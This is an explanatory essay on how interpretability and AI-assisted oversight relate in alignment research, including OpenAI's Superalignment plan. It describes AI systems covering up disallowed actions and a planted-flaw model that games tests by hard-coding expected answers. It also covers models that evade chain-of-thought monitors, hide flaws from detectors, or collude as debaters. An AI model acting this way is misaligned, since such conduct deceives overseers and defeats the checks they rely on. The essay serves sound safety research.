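# Whether interpretability must mature before AI-assisted alignment research is relied on

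## Interpretability, AI-assisted oversight and the question of order

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations and not only from its outputs. AI-assisted oversight, also called scalable oversight, uses AI systems to help people judge or supervise the work of AI systems. Developers want both, and they also want to hand a large share of alignment research to AI systems. People may need to be able to read an AI system's internal workings before they should trust it with that research, but they may not be able to learn how unless AI does much of the reading.

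Alignment is still unsolved, so developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents, systems that work through long tasks with little supervision, will behave as intended. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute, cites recent incidents in which they did not, one during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement by the developer of the Claude models, uses chess to explain the underlying difficulty. A grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but the reverse is very hard, and people who supervise a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position.

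### When people cannot judge the work

Developers commonly shape a language model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate several answers to the same request. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. The method works because judging an answer is usually quicker and easier than writing a good one. But it depends on accurate ratings, so if raters reward wrong answers that look right, training produces more of them.

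Anthropic describes several ways in which the ratings can fail. Raters may not know enough to judge, the system may fool them, or judging well may take too much effort to do at the scale training needs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives a sense of how much people miss. Researchers at OpenAI had a model critique ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". When a critique identified a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of those cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who looked at "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the unaided raters, since the 24% comes only from answers the critic had already flagged, but the gap is large.

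Inside AI companies, the volume of AI-generated work is a more pressing problem than its difficulty. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume of such work threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces anything an expert couldn't understand.

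AI-assisted oversight attempts to repair the rating step. In its simplest form, a second model, the critic, reads an answer and points out its flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) showed that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code, and their example shows its appeal. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it lies inside a directory called "/safedir". The answer tests whether the file's path starts with that text. The critic flags the test as insecure because somebody could give another directory a similar name. A reviewer who had overlooked this can confirm it in seconds without trusting the critic, since "/safedir-old/passwords" also starts with "/safedir" and the function would open it.

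On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but the model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

That division of labour works only as long as the person really checks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Unaided groups of three raters did about as well as the AI, 62.5% correct against 65.3%, but they made different mistakes, so in principle each could correct the other. In practice, help from the AI brought little of that benefit. When raters saw three candidate answers from a model, their overall accuracy barely changed,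 but on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones where a supervisor is needed, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Raters given a different form of help, which split each task into smaller ones, were two points more accurate overall but showed a similar fall on the questions the model got wrong. The raters were online workers, not alignment researchers, and the comparison does not establish that the help caused the drop.

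More elaborate schemes include debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments. In recursive reward modelling, AI evaluators help supervise other evaluators, in a chain that ends in human judgment. Process reward models score the intermediate steps of a solution instead of only its result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls it premature to rank the three for agents in real use. The evidence for debate is mainly theoretical, and the evidence for step-by-step scoring comes mostly from mathematics and code, where someone can verify each step.

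These arrangements differ in their level of reliance, meaning how much people decide on an AI system's word. Reliance ranges from suggestions that people check, like the file-path bug, to judgments that nobody rechecks. The automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does a large share of alignment research with limited human direction, is near the high end. An intermediate level of reliance is already ordinary practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. On this scale, leading means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research, not just alignment. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that a person can approve a result without understanding it.

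### What outward behaviour leaves open

The obvious way to find out whether an automated researcher deserves such reliance is to watch it work and test it hard. This produces behavioural evidence, which is drawn only from what a model writes and does.

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well under testing while having aims its developers would reject. In 2023 Anthropic considered what developers could conclude if better training produced models that passed even very hard tests, including "honeypot" tests, which tempt a system to misbehave when it appears safe to do so. Developers should expect that result whether the models are aligned or are deceptively aligned and capable enough to recognise a test. Anthropic judged that telling the two cases apart was nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult with interpretability". *The Urgency of Interpretability*,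 by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, compares behavioural testing for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answers may be informative but nobody would rely on them.

This argument concerns what behavioural evidence can establish in principle. It does not show that any existing model is deceptively aligned, and when Amodei wrote, he knew of no solid evidence of deception in truly real-world settings. Lindsey (2026) has since reported, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Claude and other AI systems have attempted to cover up disallowed actions. A model can cover up an action without having a lasting hidden aim, but such attempts weaken the case for taking a model's account of itself at face value.

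Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text comes closer to a model's reasoning than other behavioural evidence does. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading it for signs of an intent to misbehave. The reader is often another AI model, so chain-of-thought monitoring is also a form of AI-assisted oversight. Korbak and colleagues called the method promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile.

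The warning has held up. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing the steps down, and that reinforcement learning can increase its control over what its written reasoning contains. Neither is a perfect measure of how easily a monitor would catch misbehaviour, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who test models before release for the AI Security Institute, found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

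### Looking inside a model

The alternative is to examine the computation itself. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to predict the next piece of text. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Developers can record all of them, but interpreting them is hard because what they stand for emerged from training rather than from anyone's design.

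Researchers first looked for meaning in single neurons, the network's smallest units, and found that most take part in several unrelated tasks. Models appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons, an effect called superposition. Researchers therefore use additional software to separate this mixture into features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or hesitation. A circuit is a chain of features that drive one another and lead to an output. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of the field, is the attempt to break a whole network down into features and circuits.

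Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The output alone doesn't show whether the model worked through Texas or had memorised a similar sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which. They then grouped related features by hand. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to push the model towards "Austin". The model also used a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step.

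The tracing used a stand-in, so its result was only a hypothesis about the real model, which the researchers tested by intervening in that model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features dropped, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only been reciting a memorised sentence about Dallas, swapping the state should not have produced the new state's capital.

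Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A known fact about Texas is also far easier to find than a concealed aim, because nobody can say in advance which features would reveal the aim.

Interpretability does not always require tracing a full circuit. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a tool called the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In preliminary tests, it revealed the hidden middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a shift towards such practical tools at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic a year later. "Mature" interpretability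 can therefore mean a complete account of how a model works or, more modestly, tools that reliably catch particular kinds of problems.

### Each method needs the other

People want interpretability so that they can check the AI systems that help them, but a large model has too many parts for people to interpret without such help. This mutual dependence raises the question of which should come first.

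Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. He also expected millions of circuits, of which researchers had traced only a few by hand. With 30 million features, Anthropic was already using an AI system to work out what they meant.

AI has since taken over much of the manual work in the Dallas example. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that traces circuits in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, sorts the features into groups and has language models describe each group in words. A second model then predicts each group's behavior from the description alone, and the description is scored on how close the prediction is. On questions about state capitals, the pipeline recovered groups for "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". Its descriptions of what the groups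 respond to scored about as well as human ones, and its descriptions of what they promote scored better. This method also depends on the models being trustworthy, because an untrustworthy model that wrote or scored the descriptions could mislabel the feature that people needed to see.

If time were unlimited, developers could resolve this by having people check every label. Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he feared that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

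Some argue that interpretability should come first. They would confine AI systems to work that people can check until researchers can read a model's internals well enough to expose a hidden aim. This would delay wider use of AI in alignment research, perhaps for a long time if interpretability itself needs AI labour.

Others would put AI assistance first, relying at first on human review and behavioural tests and using the extra labour to improve everything else, including interpretability. OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan leaned towards this approach. It aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, with interpretability as one of several checks. Anthropic's plan gives interpretability a larger role, as an independent test that developers keep out of training.

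The remaining answer is to develop interpretability and AI assistance together, in stages. AI systems would label features and write critiques now, while people can still verify much of the work, and developers would rely on them more only as interpretability improved. This plan needs a rule for how much more reliance a given improvement justifies.

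## What it means for one method to depend on another

People who say interpretability must come first may be making quite different claims, and evidence for one claim can be irrelevant to another.

The strongest claim is that interpretability is a strict prerequisite, meaning that AI-assisted oversight should not be used at all until interpretability is mature. Existing practice is strong evidence against this, because reviewers can already use a critique like the one of the insecure file check without knowing anything about how the critic works internally.

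A more modest claim is that the two methods are complements, meaning that progress on one raises the value of progress on the other. Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak examined how interpretability could help several oversight schemes. In a debate, a judge who could see what was influencing a debater at a given step would be more likely to spot a lie. In recursive reward modelling, the AI evaluator could score another system's internal reasoning as well as its behaviour, and people might never look at the interpretability tool's output. In iterated amplification, people use a model's help to do harder work, train a new model to match the result, and repeat. The tool might then only have to compare each model with its predecessor, which could be easier than explaining either one from scratch. These examples don't settle which method should come first, because progress on debate would also make interpretability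 tools more useful.

The two methods could instead be substitutes, so that progress on one lowers the value of progress on the other. If both are used to find the same hidden aims, the more oversight finds, the fewer are left for interpretability. Someone who expected oversight to improve quickly would then have a reason to spend less on interpretability.

Interpretability could also be a prerequisite only above some level of reliance. Most interpretability-first plans need this version of the claim, since they already allow AI work that people can check. Anyone defending it has to say which tasks are above that level and how good interpretability must be before developers rely on AI for them.

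### Two formulas with opposite advice

Let *a* be the chance that AI-assisted oversight works and *b* the chance that interpretability works. Assume for now that the two succeed or fail independently.

Sometimes both methods must work, as when developers want a model that is aligned and that they have good grounds to rely on. Oversight has to supply ratings good enough to train the model, and interpretability has to confirm that the training instilled the intended aims. Interpretability can't make up for bad ratings here because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, an audit that finds a misaligned model offers no next step except to train another and hope. If oversight works with probability *a* and interpretability with probability *b*, the chance of success is *ab*. A small increase in *b* raises that chance by *a* times the increase, so interpretability is worth more when oversight is good,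 and the methods are complements.

In other cases either method is enough on its own. Suppose both screen a finished model for a hidden aim, and an alarm from either one stops its release. The chance of catching the problem is *a* + *b* − *ab*, where subtracting *ab* avoids double-counting the cases that both catch. A gain in *b* raises this chance by only (1 − *a*) times as much. The methods are therefore substitutes, because interpretability adds less when oversight is good.

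With invented figures of 80% for oversight and 60% for interpretability, a ten-point improvement has these effects:

| | Both must work | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success now | 48% | 92% |
| Oversight improves to 90% | 54% | 96% |
| Interpretability improves to 70% | 56% | 94% |

The ten-point improvement helps more on the weaker method, interpretability, if a task needs both methods to work, and on the stronger method if either is enough. So two people who agree on how well each method works can still disagree about which to fund if they have different tasks in mind.

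A ten-point improvement rarely costs the same for both methods, however. For successive defences against a catastrophe, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, multiply the chances that a danger gets past each layer, and advise comparing how many times a given budget could halve each chance. In the example above, oversight misses 20% of problems and interpretability misses 40%, so 8% get past both. Halving either miss rate brings that to 4%, so the better investment is the cheaper halving. That may well be interpretability, if it is less developed and has easy gains left. Once the easy gains in one layer run out, the other becomes the better investment, so a large enough budget should usually be split between both, even when they are substitutes. Timing also matters, because an improvement that arrives after a decision cannot inform it.

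Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not model interactions between the layers. For oversight and interpretability, that omission could be serious.

### When two checks share a failure

In another example with invented figures, oversight misses 20 of 100 misaligned models, and interpretability used alone misses 40. If the two checks are independent, interpretability also misses 40% of the 20 models that oversight missed, so both checks miss eight.

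Now suppose the same AI system does the oversight and runs the interpretability tool. Whatever makes it overlook a problem in a model's behaviour also makes it overlook signs of that problem in the model's activations. Interpretability still misses 40 models, but those 40 include all 20 that oversight missed, so the joint miss rate is 20%, the same as with oversight alone.

Interpretability has the same overall miss rate in both cases. Its value as a second check depends on how often it catches the models that oversight missed, which testing the tool on its own doesn't measure. The gap between the two cases widens as developers add more checks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if their failures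 always coincide.

Programs written separately can still share mistakes when parts of the problem are hard for everyone. Software engineers had proposed making critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this idea with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from a single specification. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. The students had been told not to discuss the project, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves,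 which gives wrong answers when the computer works to limited precision.

AI judges show a similar pattern. To measure it, researchers have to allow for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A standard measure takes the agreement beyond that level as a share of the most there could be:

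*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agreed in this sense on 91% of questions, *k* would be 0.5, and both would be wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of the 1% expected by chance.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure and applied it to nine AI judges. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate when the questions were multiple choice. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that mistakes are more alike among more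 accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another class of AI judge and finds that errors are correlated between the two classes too. The data could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training and disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

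All these comparisons concern judgments of outputs. They don't establish that an AI system which misses a flaw in a model's behaviour will also miss it in the activations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, offer some evidence of how that could happen. They gave an AI investigator tools for finding flaws that they had planted in other models. One model had a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. An interpretability tool found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and failed to find the habit. It made a similar mistake with purely behavioural evidence when summaries of another model's conversations explicitly described its growing enthusiasm and the investigator took this for flattery. An AI system that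 misinterprets both kinds of evidence could fail at oversight and interpretability together, although these two examples come from different models and so don't measure how often the two failures occur together.

Dung and Mai offer a more hopeful argument from theory. They listed seven conditions under which alignment techniques might fail and checked techniques against each one. They expect debate to hold up if a model becomes deceptive early in training, but to fail if the debaters collude or if judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it. They expect roughly the opposite of representation engineering, which finds and adjusts the patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The one clear weakness the two share is that a model may behave well in training but generalise badly outside it. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They also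 treat collusion as irrelevant to representation engineering, which is true only while no other AI system operates the tool or interprets its results.

### A ladder of reliance

How much a shared failure matters depends on which tasks developers have handed over to AI. The five tasks below are ordered from least to most reliance on AI.

| What the AI system does | What an error costs | Whether people can still catch it |
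|---|---|---|
| Suggests ideas | Time spent on a poor idea | Usually, because people choose what to try |
| Runs experiments | A false result that later work builds on | Often, by inspecting and rerunning the work, but only for a sample once the volume is large |
| Grades results | The same misjudgment across everything it grades | Only if people regrade a sample and can judge the work themselves |
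| Supplies the training signal | A flaw in the next model's behaviour or aims | Seldom in the individual ratings; later tests of the model may reveal it |
| Certifies a successor | Release of a misaligned model, which may then help to certify the next one | Possibly not before it does serious harm |

Difficulty does not determine a task's place on this ladder. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment project, separated the engineering work of implementing and running experiments from the larger question of which experiments to run. Answering that question takes more insight, but an AI system that only proposes experiments is on the bottom rung. If it also chooses among the proposals and nobody reviews the choice, developers are relying on it far more.

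Even routine experiments involve judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated researcher that writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden objective) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and adjust its behavior. A human reviewer would easily catch this. People can review less where software can verify the result, and *Prospects for alignment automation* bases its case for automating interpretability research on the possibility of such verification. It expresses much less confidence about alignment problems that lack a well-specified objective.

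Errors become harder to find once an AI system's judgments feed into training. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. Errors spread further if AI systems doing research also design the measures of alignment that other AI systems then try to improve, because any flaw in a measure affects every later result.

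Certification is different because the usual way of correcting scientific mistakes may not be available. Physicists could believe in the luminiferous aether for decades and then abandon it, but developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI researchers helps to assess the next, so an early mistake can affect every later assessment. The evidence may also look stronger than it is, because ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming could all rest on the same mistaken assumption about how such models work.

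Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI system involved. On the lower rungs, people can mostly evaluate the research itself. On the higher rungs, they have to rely more on what they know about the system, which makes interpretability more valuable.

The ladder also shows how a substitute can become a prerequisite. Suppose again that oversight misses 20% of bad models. Oversight is enough for a task that tolerates a miss rate of 25%. For a task that tolerates only 10%, a second check has to catch at least half of the models that oversight missed, and for 1% it has to catch at least 19 out of 20. If interpretability is the only second check available, it is a prerequisite for those tasks. If oversight's miss rate fell to 5%, it would meet the 10% standard without a second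 check.

### What would count as mature

Whether interpretability is mature therefore depends on the task, and developers need measurements to decide it.

The obvious measure of an interpretability tool is its detection rate on planted-flaw models, which researchers have trained to have a known misalignment. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 of them with 14 kinds of flaw, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. Using only ordinary chat, the AI investigator identified the flaw in 35.5% of its attempts, so a tool deserves credit only for improving on that rate. The detection rate may also overstate how well a tool would find unplanted flaws, because narrow training of this kind tends to change a small and readable part of a model's internals. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training could be more diffuse and harder to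 find.

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a tool that flags every model will catch every flawed one. The investigator in *AuditBench* could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, so up to nine wrong guesses did not count against it. That is reasonable for comparing tools, but developers would have to follow up every alarm. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, two of them misaligned, a tool that flags 60% of misaligned models and 10% of sound ones would raise, on average, about one true alarm and ten false ones. Developers who keep finding nothing may start to explain the alarms away. Sheshadri and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they adjusted models' activations to make them more honest. The models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, the investigator pursued false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

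Tools must also keep working on new models. The same experiments included models that learned their flaw from documents describing it. Some were trained not to confess the flaw by a weaker method, and others by a stronger one. With the weaker training, tools that look inside the model raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points. Nobody knows which training method best resembles the process that will give future models their flaws, so a good result on one kind of model is weak evidence that a tool will work on the next.

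The last requirement is independence, both from training and from the other checks. If developers train a model until an interpretability tool stops flagging problems, the model may only have learned to hide them. Kirk and colleagues were unsure whether punishing detected deceit would produce honesty or "just cleverer deceitful behaviour". This risk is the reason to keep a test out of training, which is central to Anthropic's plan.

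Independence from oversight is harder to measure, because the relevant cases are the flawed models that oversight has already missed. If oversight missed 20% of 56 planted-flaw models, only about 11 would be left to test. A tool whose true miss rate on such models is one in five would still have roughly a one in 12 chance of catching all 11. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs at NASA. They argue that experiments cannot establish that the programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. Certifying a very capable successor may well require reliability that high, in which case planted-flaw tests alone could not show that interpretability was ready for the task.

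## OpenAI's Superalignment plan: interpretability as one check among several

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence, its word for AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to lead the work, headed by Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined them.

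The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of computing power and have it do most of the remaining work of aligning a superintelligence. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, *Jan Leike on OpenAI's massive push to make superintelligence safe*, Leike said that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive could solve the problem. Aligning the next model up looked substantially easier to him. An AI system as capable as the people who did that could then align the model after it, and so on. This required developers to become confident enough in each new model to let it do alignment research, and most of the plan concerned how they would gain that confidence.

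### Three steps, four years and a fifth of the compute

First, OpenAI needed a training signal for tasks that people find hard to judge. Part of it would come from AI-assisted oversight, and the rest from studying generalization, meaning how a model trained on work people can supervise behaves on work they can't.

The second step was to validate the trained model. OpenAI intended to automate the search for both bad behaviour and what it called "problematic internals". Interpretability was therefore one of the two parts of this step, and AI systems would do much of the searching.

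In the third step, the team would test the whole pipeline by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment. In his AXRP interview that July, Leike said the aim was to detect such models, not to repair them. The team would give them harmless secret goals, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase or running a Python command that does nothing. He compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security just by getting inside and shaking your hand. He also wanted to know how much help a model needed before it could lie consistently enough to pass. If researchers had to give it hints and guide it at every stage, existing models were probably far from lying that well on their own.

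Leike planned backwards from mid-2027. He planned for the team to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building one by mid-2026. He admitted that this depended on progress he didn't control. The team had tried to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough to be very useful.

OpenAI also pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over the four years. Leike called this "not a small amount". But the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's compute grew tenfold, the pledge would come to 2% of the total. The pledge was also hard for outsiders to check, because OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment in general, expected many teams to contribute, and didn't say how much the new team would receive in any one year.

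### Leike's case for using AI first

The plan assumes that people can judge alignment research they could not have produced. Leike thought recognising a good paper was much easier than writing one, just as choosing a good smartphone is easier than building one. If so, people can supervise an AI researcher somewhat better than themselves, and a critic model can help them supervise more capable ones, because criticising research is also easier than doing it.

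He didn't think judging research was easy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he pointed out that fake research has sometimes gone undetected for decades, and that a misaligned system could nudge people into adopting techniques that don't work.

Later work supports his claim where researchers have a reliable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and used its benchmark scores to improve the method. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks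 could measure whether a fix worked without relying on fallible human judgment. They contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight, the kind of research Leike wanted to automate.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Leike for AXRP, raised a different problem. A system creative and far-sighted enough to do alignment research might already be dangerous, and if developers could align it, it might have little left to solve. Leike answered that the system wouldn't need long-term goals of its own. Developers could give it small tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting what to try after a paper, and combine the results. He thought it was acceptable that this might waste some of the system's ability, because an internal research tool doesn't have to compete for customers as a chatbot does.

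Filan saw a tension between small tasks and Leike's hope of automating 99% or even 99.9% of the work, since choosing the next experiment well requires understanding the whole project. Leike's solution was to put the broader goals in the prompt and have people reward suggestions that looked promising, without waiting years to see how they turned out. This keeps the tasks short but makes human approval the training signal for research judgment, where people are least sure what good work looks like.

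### Why validation had to stay out of training

Leike distinguished methods that train a model from methods that validate it. A model that only pretended to help with alignment research would do as well as a sincere one on anything developers reward. He therefore wanted held-out tests, meaning models would not be "directly selected on passing the validation tests".

His first example was interpretability. A model would fail the check if its internals showed signs that it was secretly plotting, no matter what its answers looked like. Developers could also use generalization, supervising a model on the easy parts of a problem and then cross-checking it on the hard parts, where it might otherwise deceive them.

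More than one kind of validation was available, so Leike could call interpretability "neither necessary, nor sufficient". He saw a good chance of solving alignment from models' behaviour alone, and he had no good account of how even completely solved interpretability would align a superintelligence. He still thought it would be "crazy" not to try interpretability, since researchers can measure every activation in a network exactly and change any value, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

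In 2023 he knew of no decisive interpretability result on a language model. Discovering an unknown fact about a large reward model, for example, would have impressed him, especially if it exposed bad behaviour that the model encouraged. He expected researchers would need automation to examine a whole model in detail, and his team had already used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in the much smaller GPT-2.

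Leike's claim that interpretability isn't necessary assumes that another method could take its place. He needed some way to distinguish an aligned model from one pretending to be aligned, and he was betting that at least one of several would work. If generalization and behavioural tests both proved unreliable against a capable pretender, then by his own reasoning interpretability would become a prerequisite for handing alignment research over to AI.

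### Finding out what a critic leaves unsaid

A critic model is useful only if it reports the problems it can detect. Leike's team could test this without an expert who already knew the right answer.

Researchers take a response and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They train the model as a discriminator, which only has to tell flawed versions from originals. Separately, they ask the model for a written critique and count how often it mentions the flaw. The discriminator-critique gap is the difference between the two scores.

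Suppose the discriminator is right 90% of the time. Guessing alone would be right 50% of the time, so 90% suggests that it recognises about 80 flaws in every 100 and guesses on the rest. If the model's critiques mention only 50 of the 100, it leaves out about 30 flaws that it could have reported.

Leike said a large gap would be very worrying, because it would mean that either the oversight method is failing to draw out what the model knows or the assistant isn't trying to help. A small gap is somewhat reassuring, particularly about sabotage. If one copy of a model hid malicious code, another copy would presumably recognise it and say so. But a small gap gives no information about flaws that the model can't recognise, because those lower both scores.

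The measure also assumes that training a discriminator brings out any relevant information in the model. Leike argued that this training adjusts the whole network and can therefore use information from anywhere in it. He imagined a single neuron that registered whether code was bad, though he stressed that real networks don't work like that. The number of examples needed to find it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. If each example ruled out half of the remaining candidates, about 20 would be enough to pick one neuron out of a million. The discriminator therefore does part of what people want from interpretability, because it uses information in the activations without anyone having to understand them. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its announcement that models might one day detect and undermine supervision during training, in which case the discriminator's score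 could be misleadingly low.

Filan worried that people could train a critic to write critiques that sound good to them, use it to help judge the next critic, and become steadily better at finding things that only seem like problems. The discriminator might learn the same mistake, and the small gap between it and the critic would then be falsely reassuring.

Leike called this "a really important, valid concern". He proposed measuring the problem by training a deceptive model and seeing whether oversight flagged it. He also suggested having AI systems plant the flaws and state why each altered version was worse, so that people only had to verify the reason. Filan agreed that it may be harder to fool someone into thinking a sound answer has been damaged than into accepting a bad one. Leike then withdrew the term "ground truth" for such data. His proposals let researchers test for the problem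 but don't remove it, because the tests still depend on people recognising a valid reason.

### What the experiments found

The first critique experiments predate the Superalignment team. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. People given the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws, and the critiques helped even with summaries that other people had deliberately made misleading. The same work introduced a comparison between models' ability to discriminate and their ability to critique, which suggested that even large models have relevant knowledge that they do not put into their critiques.

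In 2024, McAleese and colleagues asked people to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had just found it. This let them train and test the critic on bugs whose locations they already knew. The critic caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported nonexistent bugs, which looks like a mild case of what Filan feared.

The team's best-known experiment tested generalization. Nobody can yet study people supervising a superintelligence, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. If the large model simply copied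 its supervisor, it would do no better than the small one. They measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

Performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

For instance, if the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on weak labels, then training on weak labels has recovered half of the gap.

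The actual result was roughly that when GPT-4 was trained on 22 language tasks using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. Burns and colleagues then changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the weak labels. It recovered nearly 80% of the gap and performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. The large model probably already had most of the relevant ability, and the weak labels mainly showed it which task to do.

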